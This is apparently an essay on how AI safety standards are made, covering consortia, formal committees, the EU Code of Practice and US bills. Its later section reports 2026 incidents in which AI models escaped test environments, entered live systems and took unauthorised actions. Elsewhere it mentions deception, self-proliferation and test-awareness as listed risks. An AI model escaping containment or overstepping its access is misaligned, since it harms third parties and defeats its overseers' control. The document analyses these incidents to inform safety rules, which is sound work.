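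### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including help with violent crime, child exploitation and breaches of privacy. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Other AI models judge the answers. Keeping half the prompts private makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking the quality of those prompts.

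The grading is the most interesting part because formal committees have found thresholds so hard to set. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives roughly as many unacceptable answers as a reference system built from openly available models, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers be unacceptable, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. Grading against a reference avoids an argument over how much harm is acceptable, but a "Good" chatbot may be no safer than its competitors.

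*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes an open development process with participants from several fields, but a list of participants does not show who prevailed when they disagreed. The chosen hazards also leave out much of what the AI Act covers, so a chatbot could get the top grade without anyone testing whether it ranks job applicants fairly.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the most exclusive of the four. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* requires members to be able to develop or deploy such models at scale, which rules out consumer groups, universities and most companies. Members must also publish guidelines for managing risks, have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, and commit to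 funding the Forum for at least three years.

At least four of the six board members listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy or public affairs. In an earlier version of *Our mission*, the Forum promised that a global advisory board, including academics and civil society, would inform its work, but the current version does not mention one.

Even so, the Forum lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk thresholds and outside assessments. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum also helps run a safety research fund that has allocated more than $10 million from developers and philanthropists. One grant paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems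 in a virology laboratory. The test is available to regulators and academics as well as companies.

The difficulty is that the members write guidance about their own obligations. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed results could help someone make a weapon, but six developers are proposing how much the public should learn about their own models. Similarly, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for precisely scoped incident reporting, which could make reports more useful but could also spare members from reporting awkward incidents.

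Three of the six members now want a body with more power. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Their model is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. A federal agency supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and brokers generally have to join. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled in the Trump administration.

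Without oversight, the authority would have to rely on its members to comply voluntarily. It would also decide which models count as frontier models and need assessment. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports fears that this could keep competitors out, especially developers of open-source models. Membership rules were still undecided, so it is too early to know whether those fears are justified.

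### Open documents and closed decisions

When consortia are accused of being less democratic than formal bodies, they can fairly reply that their work is easier to follow and join. Anyone can read MCP's specification for free and see who proposed a change and why. A programmer in Nairobi can propose a change without joining a national standards body or travelling to a plenary. The Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee meets every two weeks, records its meetings and lets anyone observe. JTC 21, by contrast, keeps its working documents confidential, and a 21-page ISO/IEC report on AI benchmarking from July 2026 costs 135 Swiss francs on the IEC's web store.

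Open-source licences offer another protection, because dissatisfied users can copy a specification and develop their own version. This protection is weak when thousands of services already use a protocol, because users of a new version would at first have no services to connect to.

Being allowed to watch and comment also does not give outsiders a right to an answer. A formal committee must at least try to reconcile conflicting views, whereas a consortium can decide that a subject is out of scope. None of these four consortia has written a standard that requires a platform to display Content Credentials or a developer to stop training a dangerous model, though it is hard to prove that members avoid such subjects because of the financial cost. Openness also varies between consortia. The Frontier Model Forum's reports are free, but outsiders cannot see how its members settled their differences.

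### How informal documents become official

These weaknesses matter more once a consortium's document gains official status, which can happen in several ways.

A consortium can submit its text to ISO or IEC. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, lets an approved organisation send a finished specification to a vote by national bodies, without the usual years of drafting. The Joint Development Foundation, C2PA's legal home, used this route for SPDX, a format for listing software components, which became an international standard in 2021. Content Credentials went to a vote at ISO as draft standard 22144. ASIS&T, a professional society, voted no. It called the technical details fine but asked for a check on the versions of other standards that the draft cites.

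C2PA is a fairer test of speed than MCP, because the same technology went through both an industry consortium and a formal standards body. EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, expected ISO approval in 2025 or 2026, around four years after C2PA's first version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that international standards bodies review their texts only every few years. C2PA revises its specification much more often, so a formal edition may also fall behind quickly.

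Consortia can also influence official texts without submitting their own. MLCommons is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on what makes a good benchmark. It has relevant experience, but it has an interest in a definition that its own benchmarks satisfy. The Frontier Model Forum commented on NIST's outline for a standard on AI testing, and NIST's website hosts the Forum's material on incident reporting.

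Legislators can refer to informal documents, sometimes without naming them. Starting in 2027, California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, requires large online platforms to detect and disclose provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. Content Credentials fit that description well, and the law supplies the duty that C2PA left out. The "industry best practices" that developers must address under SB 53 could include the Forum's reports. The European Commission is assessing an add-on to C2PA's standard as a way for publishers to opt out of AI training, according to IPTC's *C2PA FAQs*.

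Buyers can make a standard nearly compulsory without any legislation. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme for AILuminate, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. If banks and hospitals required a minimum grade in their contracts, developers would have little choice but to take the test. Google and Microsoft sell systems that these buyers would want tested, so the programme will need to be visibly independent of its backers.

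Governments are large buyers too. Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, the Commission can approve a consortium's specification for use in public procurement if it meets certain criteria, including decision-making open to all interested parties in the affected markets, a consensus process and publicly available records. C2PA and MCP could plausibly qualify, although the closed Platinum tier would raise questions. The Frontier Model Forum, as now organised, would fail the openness criterion. Legislators could reasonably apply the same criteria before they let "industry best practices" count towards compliance with a safety law.

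## Participants' reports: AI safety researchers in standards work

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, mostly publish outside the formal committees. A few have joined since about 2023, hoping to strengthen the standards.

### Cihon's case for joining

The best-known early argument for taking part came from Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written when he was at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon worried that countries competing for AI companies would relax their safety rules. He thought international standards could help because trade rules, government purchasing and multinational companies already spread them around the world. Standards committees also expect technical reasons for any change, so he thought a single researcher could have unusual influence there.

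Cihon did not expect companies to write the most important safety standards unprompted, because these standards, unlike network standards, need outside enforcement. He thought safety in basic research would be especially hard to standardise, because research is far from any sale to a customer. As a first step, he suggested a checklist for researchers to fill in before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. Later versions could add certification and real-time monitoring of large computing jobs.

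Cihon predicted that AI standards would become more politicised, and they have in both Washington and Beijing. He also noticed that leading AI developers were largely missing from the committees. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that follows SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Several years later, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and heard that OpenAI and some other advanced developers were still largely absent. Cihon also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by AI companies, become a liaison organisation, and it now has that status with the ISO/IEC AI committees.

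He was only partly right to recommend SC 42 as the best place for long-term influence. Two years later, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which gave JTC 21's standards a legal effect in Europe that SC 42's do not have by themselves. The standard he wanted for basic research does not seem to exist yet. The AI Act standards do not fill the gap, because they cover only systems that companies put on the market or into use.

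### Who joined

Koen Holtman, a Dutch member of JTC 21 who calls himself an alignment researcher, has left the fullest public record. In March 2023, at AI Safety Camp, a collaborative research programme, he led a pilot project that became the AI Standards Lab. In a job advertisement for early 2024, the Lab said it wanted to turn safety research, including work on catastrophic risks, into text that JTC 21 could use, and offered analysts $25–35 an hour. According to Good Ventures, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $200,000 grant to the Lab. That amount would pay nearly three full-time analysts for a year at the top rate.

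Other safety organisations have left much less evidence of what they did. ETUC reported that representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary as members of national delegations. Their attendance does not show what they proposed or whether anyone accepted it.

Government AI safety institutes have mostly worked alongside the standards committees rather than inside them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes were well placed to contribute, but that people who call for safety standards often don't specify which kind they mean. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' ties with the formal standards bodies appeared weak. NIST is a partial exception because it offers its "zero drafts" to these bodies.

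### What happened to the risk catalogue

The best-documented attempt to get safety research into an AI Act standard concerns an annex provisionally called the "Risk Catalogue", which the JTC 21 group writing the risk management standard planned in spring 2024. According to ETUC, it would list sources of risk, the harm each could cause and possible measures against them. A company could then use the list to check for anything it had overlooked.

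Holtman wrote a style guide for people who wanted to contribute to the catalogue. Committee members could share the guide freely, so researchers outside JTC 21 could write suitable text and ask a member to submit it. This was a sensible way to get help without breaking the confidentiality rules, although these researchers could not see the draft they were writing for.

In October 2024 the Lab published its own catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which covers general-purpose AI from the collection of training data to monitoring after release. Its entries include deception, self-proliferation (an AI system spreading copies of itself) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test). Each entry describes a risk or a measure but does not specify when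 a company must act on it. The Lab put the catalogue in the public domain so that committees could paste it into standards without asking permission or giving credit.

JTC 21 went ahead without a full catalogue and left the earlier contributions for a separate project in 2026. ETUC did not name the contributors, so it is unclear how much of the material came from the Lab.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026. According to the contents list in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it has 71 pages, including a five-page annex with examples of hazards and the harm they could cause. The annex is informative, so providers need not use it. The draft therefore keeps the idea of a list, but in a much smaller form. The annex's title no longer mentions measures against each risk, though the main text has a chapter on controlling risks in general.

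It is harder to tell whether any of the Lab's wording survived. Anyone who buys the draft can compare it with the Lab's catalogue, but nobody seems to have published a comparison. Even a close match would be weak evidence of the Lab's influence, because both texts draw on the same research and JTC 21 also used other sources, including a public library of AI threats called PLOT4ai.

Besides haste, a difference in focus was probably an obstacle. The Lab wanted to concentrate on frontier AI, while JTC 21 was writing standards for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In a November 2025 presentation, the committee's chair distinguished its standards from the Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models (Hallensleben, 2025). Some of the Lab's material therefore fit the Code better. But a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model can also behave differently when it recognises a test,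 so JTC 21 cannot leave all such risks to others.

Another limit was the Commission's definition of the "state of the art", which refers to consolidated findings that experts accept as good practice and need not include experimental research. Gipiškis and colleagues think knowledge of the risks in their catalogue already meets this definition, but they label some of the measures as experimental. So a committee could more easily require a company to consider deception than to use a particular method of detecting it.

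### Holtman's prediction about disagreement

Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can verify that a very capable AI system is safe. In undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holtman argued that this doubt need not lead to a weak standard. If the experts could not agree on how to show that a system was safe enough, the standard would give that system no way to comply. Its provider would then have to use one of the Act's other legal options or keep the product out of the EU.

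The 2026 draft seems to give a company with lax risk criteria an easier route to compliance than Holtman's argument suggests. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so a provider of a system that is hard to verify can start from criteria it wrote itself. The draft limits this freedom with about four pages on how to set the criteria and an annex on the evidence for them, and a provider that cannot meet its own criteria should still fail.

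*Standard Setting*, a later guide by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), which they revised in 2025, describes a different way of handling disagreement, in which a working group may leave out very controversial material. The resulting standard may not cover everything the Commission requested. This could still favour caution if the standard openly excludes the missing subject, because the provider would get no presumption of conformity for it. The danger is a standard that is presented as covering a requirement but omits the hardest part.

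### Why a few experts could matter

The case for joining is strongest where very few people do the drafting. One national committee officer estimated that only about five people write the standards. If that is right, one more capable writer would make a large difference. The Commission also wants more technical experts to take part.

Researchers can also join standards work without an invitation from a company or a government by applying to their national standards body. The style guide gave others a way to contribute without a committee seat. *Research Volunteers*, a notice that appears to come from the AI Standards Lab, asked for only two to five hours a week from reviewers and five to ten from writers. Writers needed some basic technical knowledge but did not have to be experts in the research they were summarising.

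The results can last for years, because providers can rely on a cited standard until a new edition replaces it. A good requirement could therefore change practice at companies that would never read a safety paper. Even an informative list of hazards could have some effect, since a company that overlooked a listed hazard would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Why researchers might stay away

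One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process. At five hours a week, that is about 390 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A researcher could write and publish a substantial safety test in that time. Part-time volunteers may also have little influence. Another interviewee contrasted civil society experts who struggle to find five hours a week with company experts who spend 80.

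More participants can slow a committee down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people who attended irregularly reopened questions the group had nearly settled. The Commission has called for more expertise, but a committee probably gains more from one safety researcher who stays for three years than from six who each stay for six months.

Confidentiality is a particular problem for academics, because they cannot publish the work as it develops, show it to an employer or ask colleagues outside the committee to check it for mistakes. According to Pouget and colleagues, CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, so a university or a funder has to pay for their time.

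Some researchers may also worry about lending credibility to a weak standard. A company could cite the safety experts on the committee as evidence that the text is rigorous, while those experts could not disclose which of their proposals the group had rejected. There does not seem to be a documented case of this in AI standards. Researchers can reduce the risk by publicly criticising the enquiry draft, which anyone can obtain. But the enquiry comes late in the process, and JTC 21 may leave the comments for the next version.

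### What the reports can establish

The public evidence comes mostly from people who chose to join, and much of it comes from Holtman, who led the Lab, wrote the style guide, co-wrote the catalogue and helped update the guide to the process. He knows the work well, but these sources are not independent of one another. The Lab also had a reason to emphasise the benefits in its advertisements, because it was trying to attract staff and volunteers. Researchers who tried standards work and left, or decided against it, have had less reason to write about it.

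Roberts and Ziosi provide a useful outside check because they also interviewed people who use standards and people who work for competing bodies, but their case study was fairness in language models. They did not set out to measure what safety researchers achieved.

No one seems to have measured the effect of adding an expert to an AI standards committee. A study could compare similar working groups with and without a safety specialist, or compare one group's drafts from before and after a specialist joined. Counting accepted comments would not be enough, because someone else might have proposed the same change. CEN-CENELEC could give a few researchers confidential access to the drafts and comments, and let them publish results that do not identify the participants.

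### Where safety experts should spend their time

Roberts and Ziosi think formal bodies should leave the newest problems to faster organisations. They propose that committees standardise established management practices, while safety institutes and consortia write detailed technical specifications, such as tests. This makes good use of each group's strengths, but companies can ignore an institute's test unless a law, a contract or a formal standard requires it.

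Researchers can also write a complete document in public and offer it to a committee later, as Cihon suggested. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) drafted *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* in public, adapting NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of general-purpose models. The Lab had planned to convert parts of an earlier version into contributions to JTC 21. Open drafting gives researchers credit and lets others correct their mistakes, but it does not give the text legal force.

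Open work on tests and risks is probably a better use of most safety researchers' time, since the committees cannot standardise methods that do not yet exist. A few should still join the committees, with enough funding to stay for several years and work the results into the drafts. The separate risk catalogue would be a good place to start, because its contributors already have material to work from and a newcomer could influence its structure before the group settles it.

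## Frontier risks: can standards made by consensus deal with them?

Safety researchers who join a committee still need the other members to accept their proposals. That may be manageable for record-keeping, but it is a bigger obstacle for the gravest risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Such a model might carry out large cyberattacks, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

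### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on consensus has four steps:

1. Consensus requires that no important interest keeps opposing the text on a substantial issue, so a costly requirement survives only if every important interest eventually accepts it.
2. Frontier developers are an important interest, because they are few, know the technology best and would pay for the requirement.
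3. They will keep opposing requirements that cost much more than their present precautions.
4. The finished standard will therefore require roughly what they already do.

Developers have less power to block a text than this argument implies. A committee can overrule an objection, and large US technology companies lost the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, largely because of the Commission. Consensus seems to favour a determined industry unless someone outside the committee can reject the result.

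Some frontier developers, such as OpenAI, are largely absent from the committees, and Roberts and Ziosi heard that these developers have little incentive to learn the procedures. A committee could write a strict standard without them, but the developers could then ignore it.

Developers also support some rules. A company that already pays for a precaution gains if its competitors have to pay too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for standards that keep people in control of the future. Anthropic has drafted its own bill for Congress. But a company will prefer rules that it can already meet, which supports the prediction that standards drift towards existing practice.

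Such a standard could still be useful for companies that lag behind. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The sceptical argument is strongest for precautions that no leading developer takes yet, and the gravest risks may need such precautions.

### Strict standards in older industries

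Industry helped write the standards for boilers, aircraft software and factory machinery, and many of them are strict. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state responded with compulsory boiler rules. The prospect of different rules in every state then gave manufacturers a reason to want a single code, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued one in 1915. US nuclear regulations now make parts of that code compulsory, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds conditions where it finds the code insufficient.

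In aviation, US regulators require that a failure that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm that rate by testing software, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure. DO-178C, a standard from the private body RTCA, instead requires evidence of how engineers wrote and checked the software. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of a decision. A process standard can therefore be strict if it specifies the work so precisely that an inspector can see when some of it is missing.

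Machine safety standards come closer to setting a numerical pass mark. ISO 13849-1 covers safety controls such as the circuit that stops a press when a worker reaches into it. For the worst hazards, the expected rate of dangerous failures must be below one per ten million hours. Manufacturers can calculate this rate because they have long records of how often switches and relays fail.

A company gains little by opposing these standards when a regulator can keep its product off the market. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate, so a manufacturer that weakened DO-178C would have to convince the regulator some other way. Regulators can also reject part of a standard. In 2015 the European Commission restricted its citation of a standard for earth-moving machines because the rules on the driver's view were inadequate.

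US nuclear operators are the closest match to frontier developers, since they too are few, expert and directly affected. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes its influence partly to the operators' fear that another accident anywhere would ruin them all. US law also makes every reactor operator contribute to compensation when the damage from one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. AI developers may share some of that fear, but they don't have to help pay for damage caused by their competitors, and they compete much harder than electricity companies did.

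These industries also learned largely from accidents, and the worst AI accident might be too large to learn from. Strict rules also don't guarantee careful checking. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification under demanding aviation rules, but Boeing underestimated the danger of its new flight-control software, and its own employees did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

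The older cases show that consensus does not always produce weak standards. They give less reason for optimism about frontier AI, because it has no long record of failures and most countries have no regulator that must approve a model before release.

### What the Oxford study recommends

Roberts and Ziosi ask what should be standardised in advanced AI, when, and by whom. They chose bias in large language models as their case because the subject is fairly mature, but the newest models have made it harder. Engineers have established ways to reduce bias in systems that classify people, such as those that sort job applicants into interview or reject. But a language model writes open-ended text, so there is often no single outcome to compare between groups of people.

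Their interviewees described other obstacles. One said that a standard built on the American "four-fifths rule" would be illegal to use in Britain. Under that rule, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Models also change so often that a certificate for one could soon lose its value, which made certifying the organisation look more practical. Few customers are powerful enough on their own to insist on a certificate, because so many kinds of business use the same models.

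Roberts and Ziosi would have formal bodies handle established "trailing-edge" practices while faster organisations write the tests. Because an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, this division of labour implies that formal bodies should wait until practice has settled. Roberts and Ziosi reject leaving everything to consortia, because companies have weak incentives to write demanding safety standards without outside pressure. They also doubt that formal bodies should rely on fast-track procedures, which are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny.

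They do not present their case as representative, and only some of it applies to frontier risks. The findings about speed and absent developers probably do. Disagreement over values should be less of an obstacle, because countries with different equality laws all want to prevent a biological attack. But evidence is scarcer, because there is no record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, whereas researchers can count how often a system rejects women.

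### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has tried to cover frontier risks without a standards committee. Thirteen independent experts drew up its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts, but the experts did not need their consensus. Drafting began in autumn 2024. The EU planned to release the Code on 2 May 2025 but published it on 10 July, according to Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025). The process took less than ten months, about a quarter of the time EN 18286 took.

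The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A provider must assess four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and look for others. It must also test its models, apply safeguards, protect the models from theft and report to the Commission's AI Office before release. Under Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the decision to develop, release or use a model depends on whether the risks are acceptable.

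However, the Code lets providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as long as they justify them. The experts who drafted it did not need consensus, yet their approach is close to JTC 21's draft on risk management, which also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider. Consensus therefore cannot be the only reason that such texts lack thresholds, and weak tests are probably another. But developers also had influence over the Code, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign.

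The text became less prescriptive during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for the most advanced models. It replaced the key performance indicators, which would have let the AI Office measure compliance, with stronger reporting commitments. It also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every provider must assess to a list of additional risks to consider. The final version has ten commitments for these models, partly because the experts merged some of the earlier ones.

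Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow European AI, according to The Decoder.

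Signing the Code has limited benefits. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does. But the Commission points out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

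The AI Act lets providers of these models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission had not requested a standard by October 2026, so the Code could remain the main text for years. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, now discusses how to apply it. These discussions should make its application more consistent, but they also give companies a regular chance to argue for lenient interpretations.

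### Frontier work in the formal bodies

None of the formal bodies seems to have a standard in progress that matches the Code's safety chapter. JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, and its freeze on new projects makes it hard to add one for frontier models. SC 42 has worked on vocabulary, benchmark quality and guidance on generative AI. Such guidance may help developers describe a risk, but it does not require them to stop a release.

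ETSI has moved faster on security. In 2025 it published 13 principles for securing AI models and systems, based on a British government code, and then turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The principles mainly protect AI from attackers and do much less about harm the AI could do to outsiders.

The closest American work is at NIST and its testing centre, CAISI. NIST's drafts on the misuse of powerful models and on measuring uplift deal directly with frontier risks, but both are voluntary guidance. They could become the detailed specifications that Roberts and Ziosi want from government institutes if a law or formal standard required companies to follow them.

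### The 2026 test incidents

Incidents in 2026 provide a practical check on these texts. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

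In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. It had happened in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same outside partner had built all four tests. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

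Several published documents covered part of this failure:

| Document | Relevance to containing a model during tests |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Calls for isolated environments to stop models escaping |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | Lists a control on separating development, test and live systems |
| EN 304 223 | Calls for separate development environments, mainly to keep attackers out |
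| ISO/IEC 42001 | Relevant only if the company's own risk assessment includes the danger |
| EN 18286 | Mainly covers high-risk systems that a provider puts on the market |

The Code came closest, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it. It also requires a provider to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of linking it to the model. That deadline does not help while the provider is unaware of the breach, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. A better rule would also require developers to search their test records regularly. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, which shows that this is feasible on a large scale.

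The Code's legal force in these cases is disputed, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing designed to gather data outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

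The AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December, the Commission was still assessing their replies and was preparing formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission's interpretation fails, the Code will be weakest when developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

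The Commission has compared these escapes to a virus leaving a laboratory. That comparison suggests a remedy, because EU law on genetically modified micro-organisms already regulates laboratory work itself and requires stricter containment for more dangerous work. The AI Act mainly covers products, and so do most of its standards.

A committee could fairly easily write rules to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic cases. The rules could require testers to confirm before each run that the environment has no route to the internet, monitor outgoing traffic, and stop the run if any appears. These precautions are established engineering practice, cheap compared with training a model, and easy for an assessor to check, and developers would have little reason to oppose them. The OpenAI case is harder to write rules for, because the models used a flaw that nobody knew about, so a single barrier was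 not enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions, so the fault lay in the model's behaviour rather than its containment.

### Rules set by governments

A government can impose a requirement that developers oppose. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the US Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. By early December Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, though none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

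| Proposal | Who tests models | Main strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets binding safety standards, but most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

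The SAFE AI Act would probably have had the most effect on the 2026 incidents. Evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that broke out of tests as a reason for the bill. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, gives less protection against a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

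The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight. It is hard to imagine a committee of developers agreeing to a standard that slowed their main business, so the sceptical argument seems right about requirements like this.

A narrower bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That ability would be valuable in an emergency, but it would not have helped in the January incident because nobody had noticed it.

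Developers can shape laws as well as standards. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The known break-ins of 2026 would probably have fallen well below those thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators might still hesitate to fail a developer that could hire someone else the next year.

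Public rule-makers also face some of the committees' difficulties. A licensing office needs a reliable test to decide which models to refuse, and without one it may approve dangerous models or block harmless ones. It has to hire experts whom developers can pay far more. Liability depends less on predicting the danger, since a court can examine what went wrong afterwards. One House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the developer or kill the people entitled to claim.

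Governments would do best to set the limits and keep the power to stop a model, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, and let committees write procedures that inspectors can check. The United States already needs such procedures urgently, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors who start in January 2027 will need specific criteria to judge whether a test environment is secure, and a committee could draft those long before anyone agrees on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.
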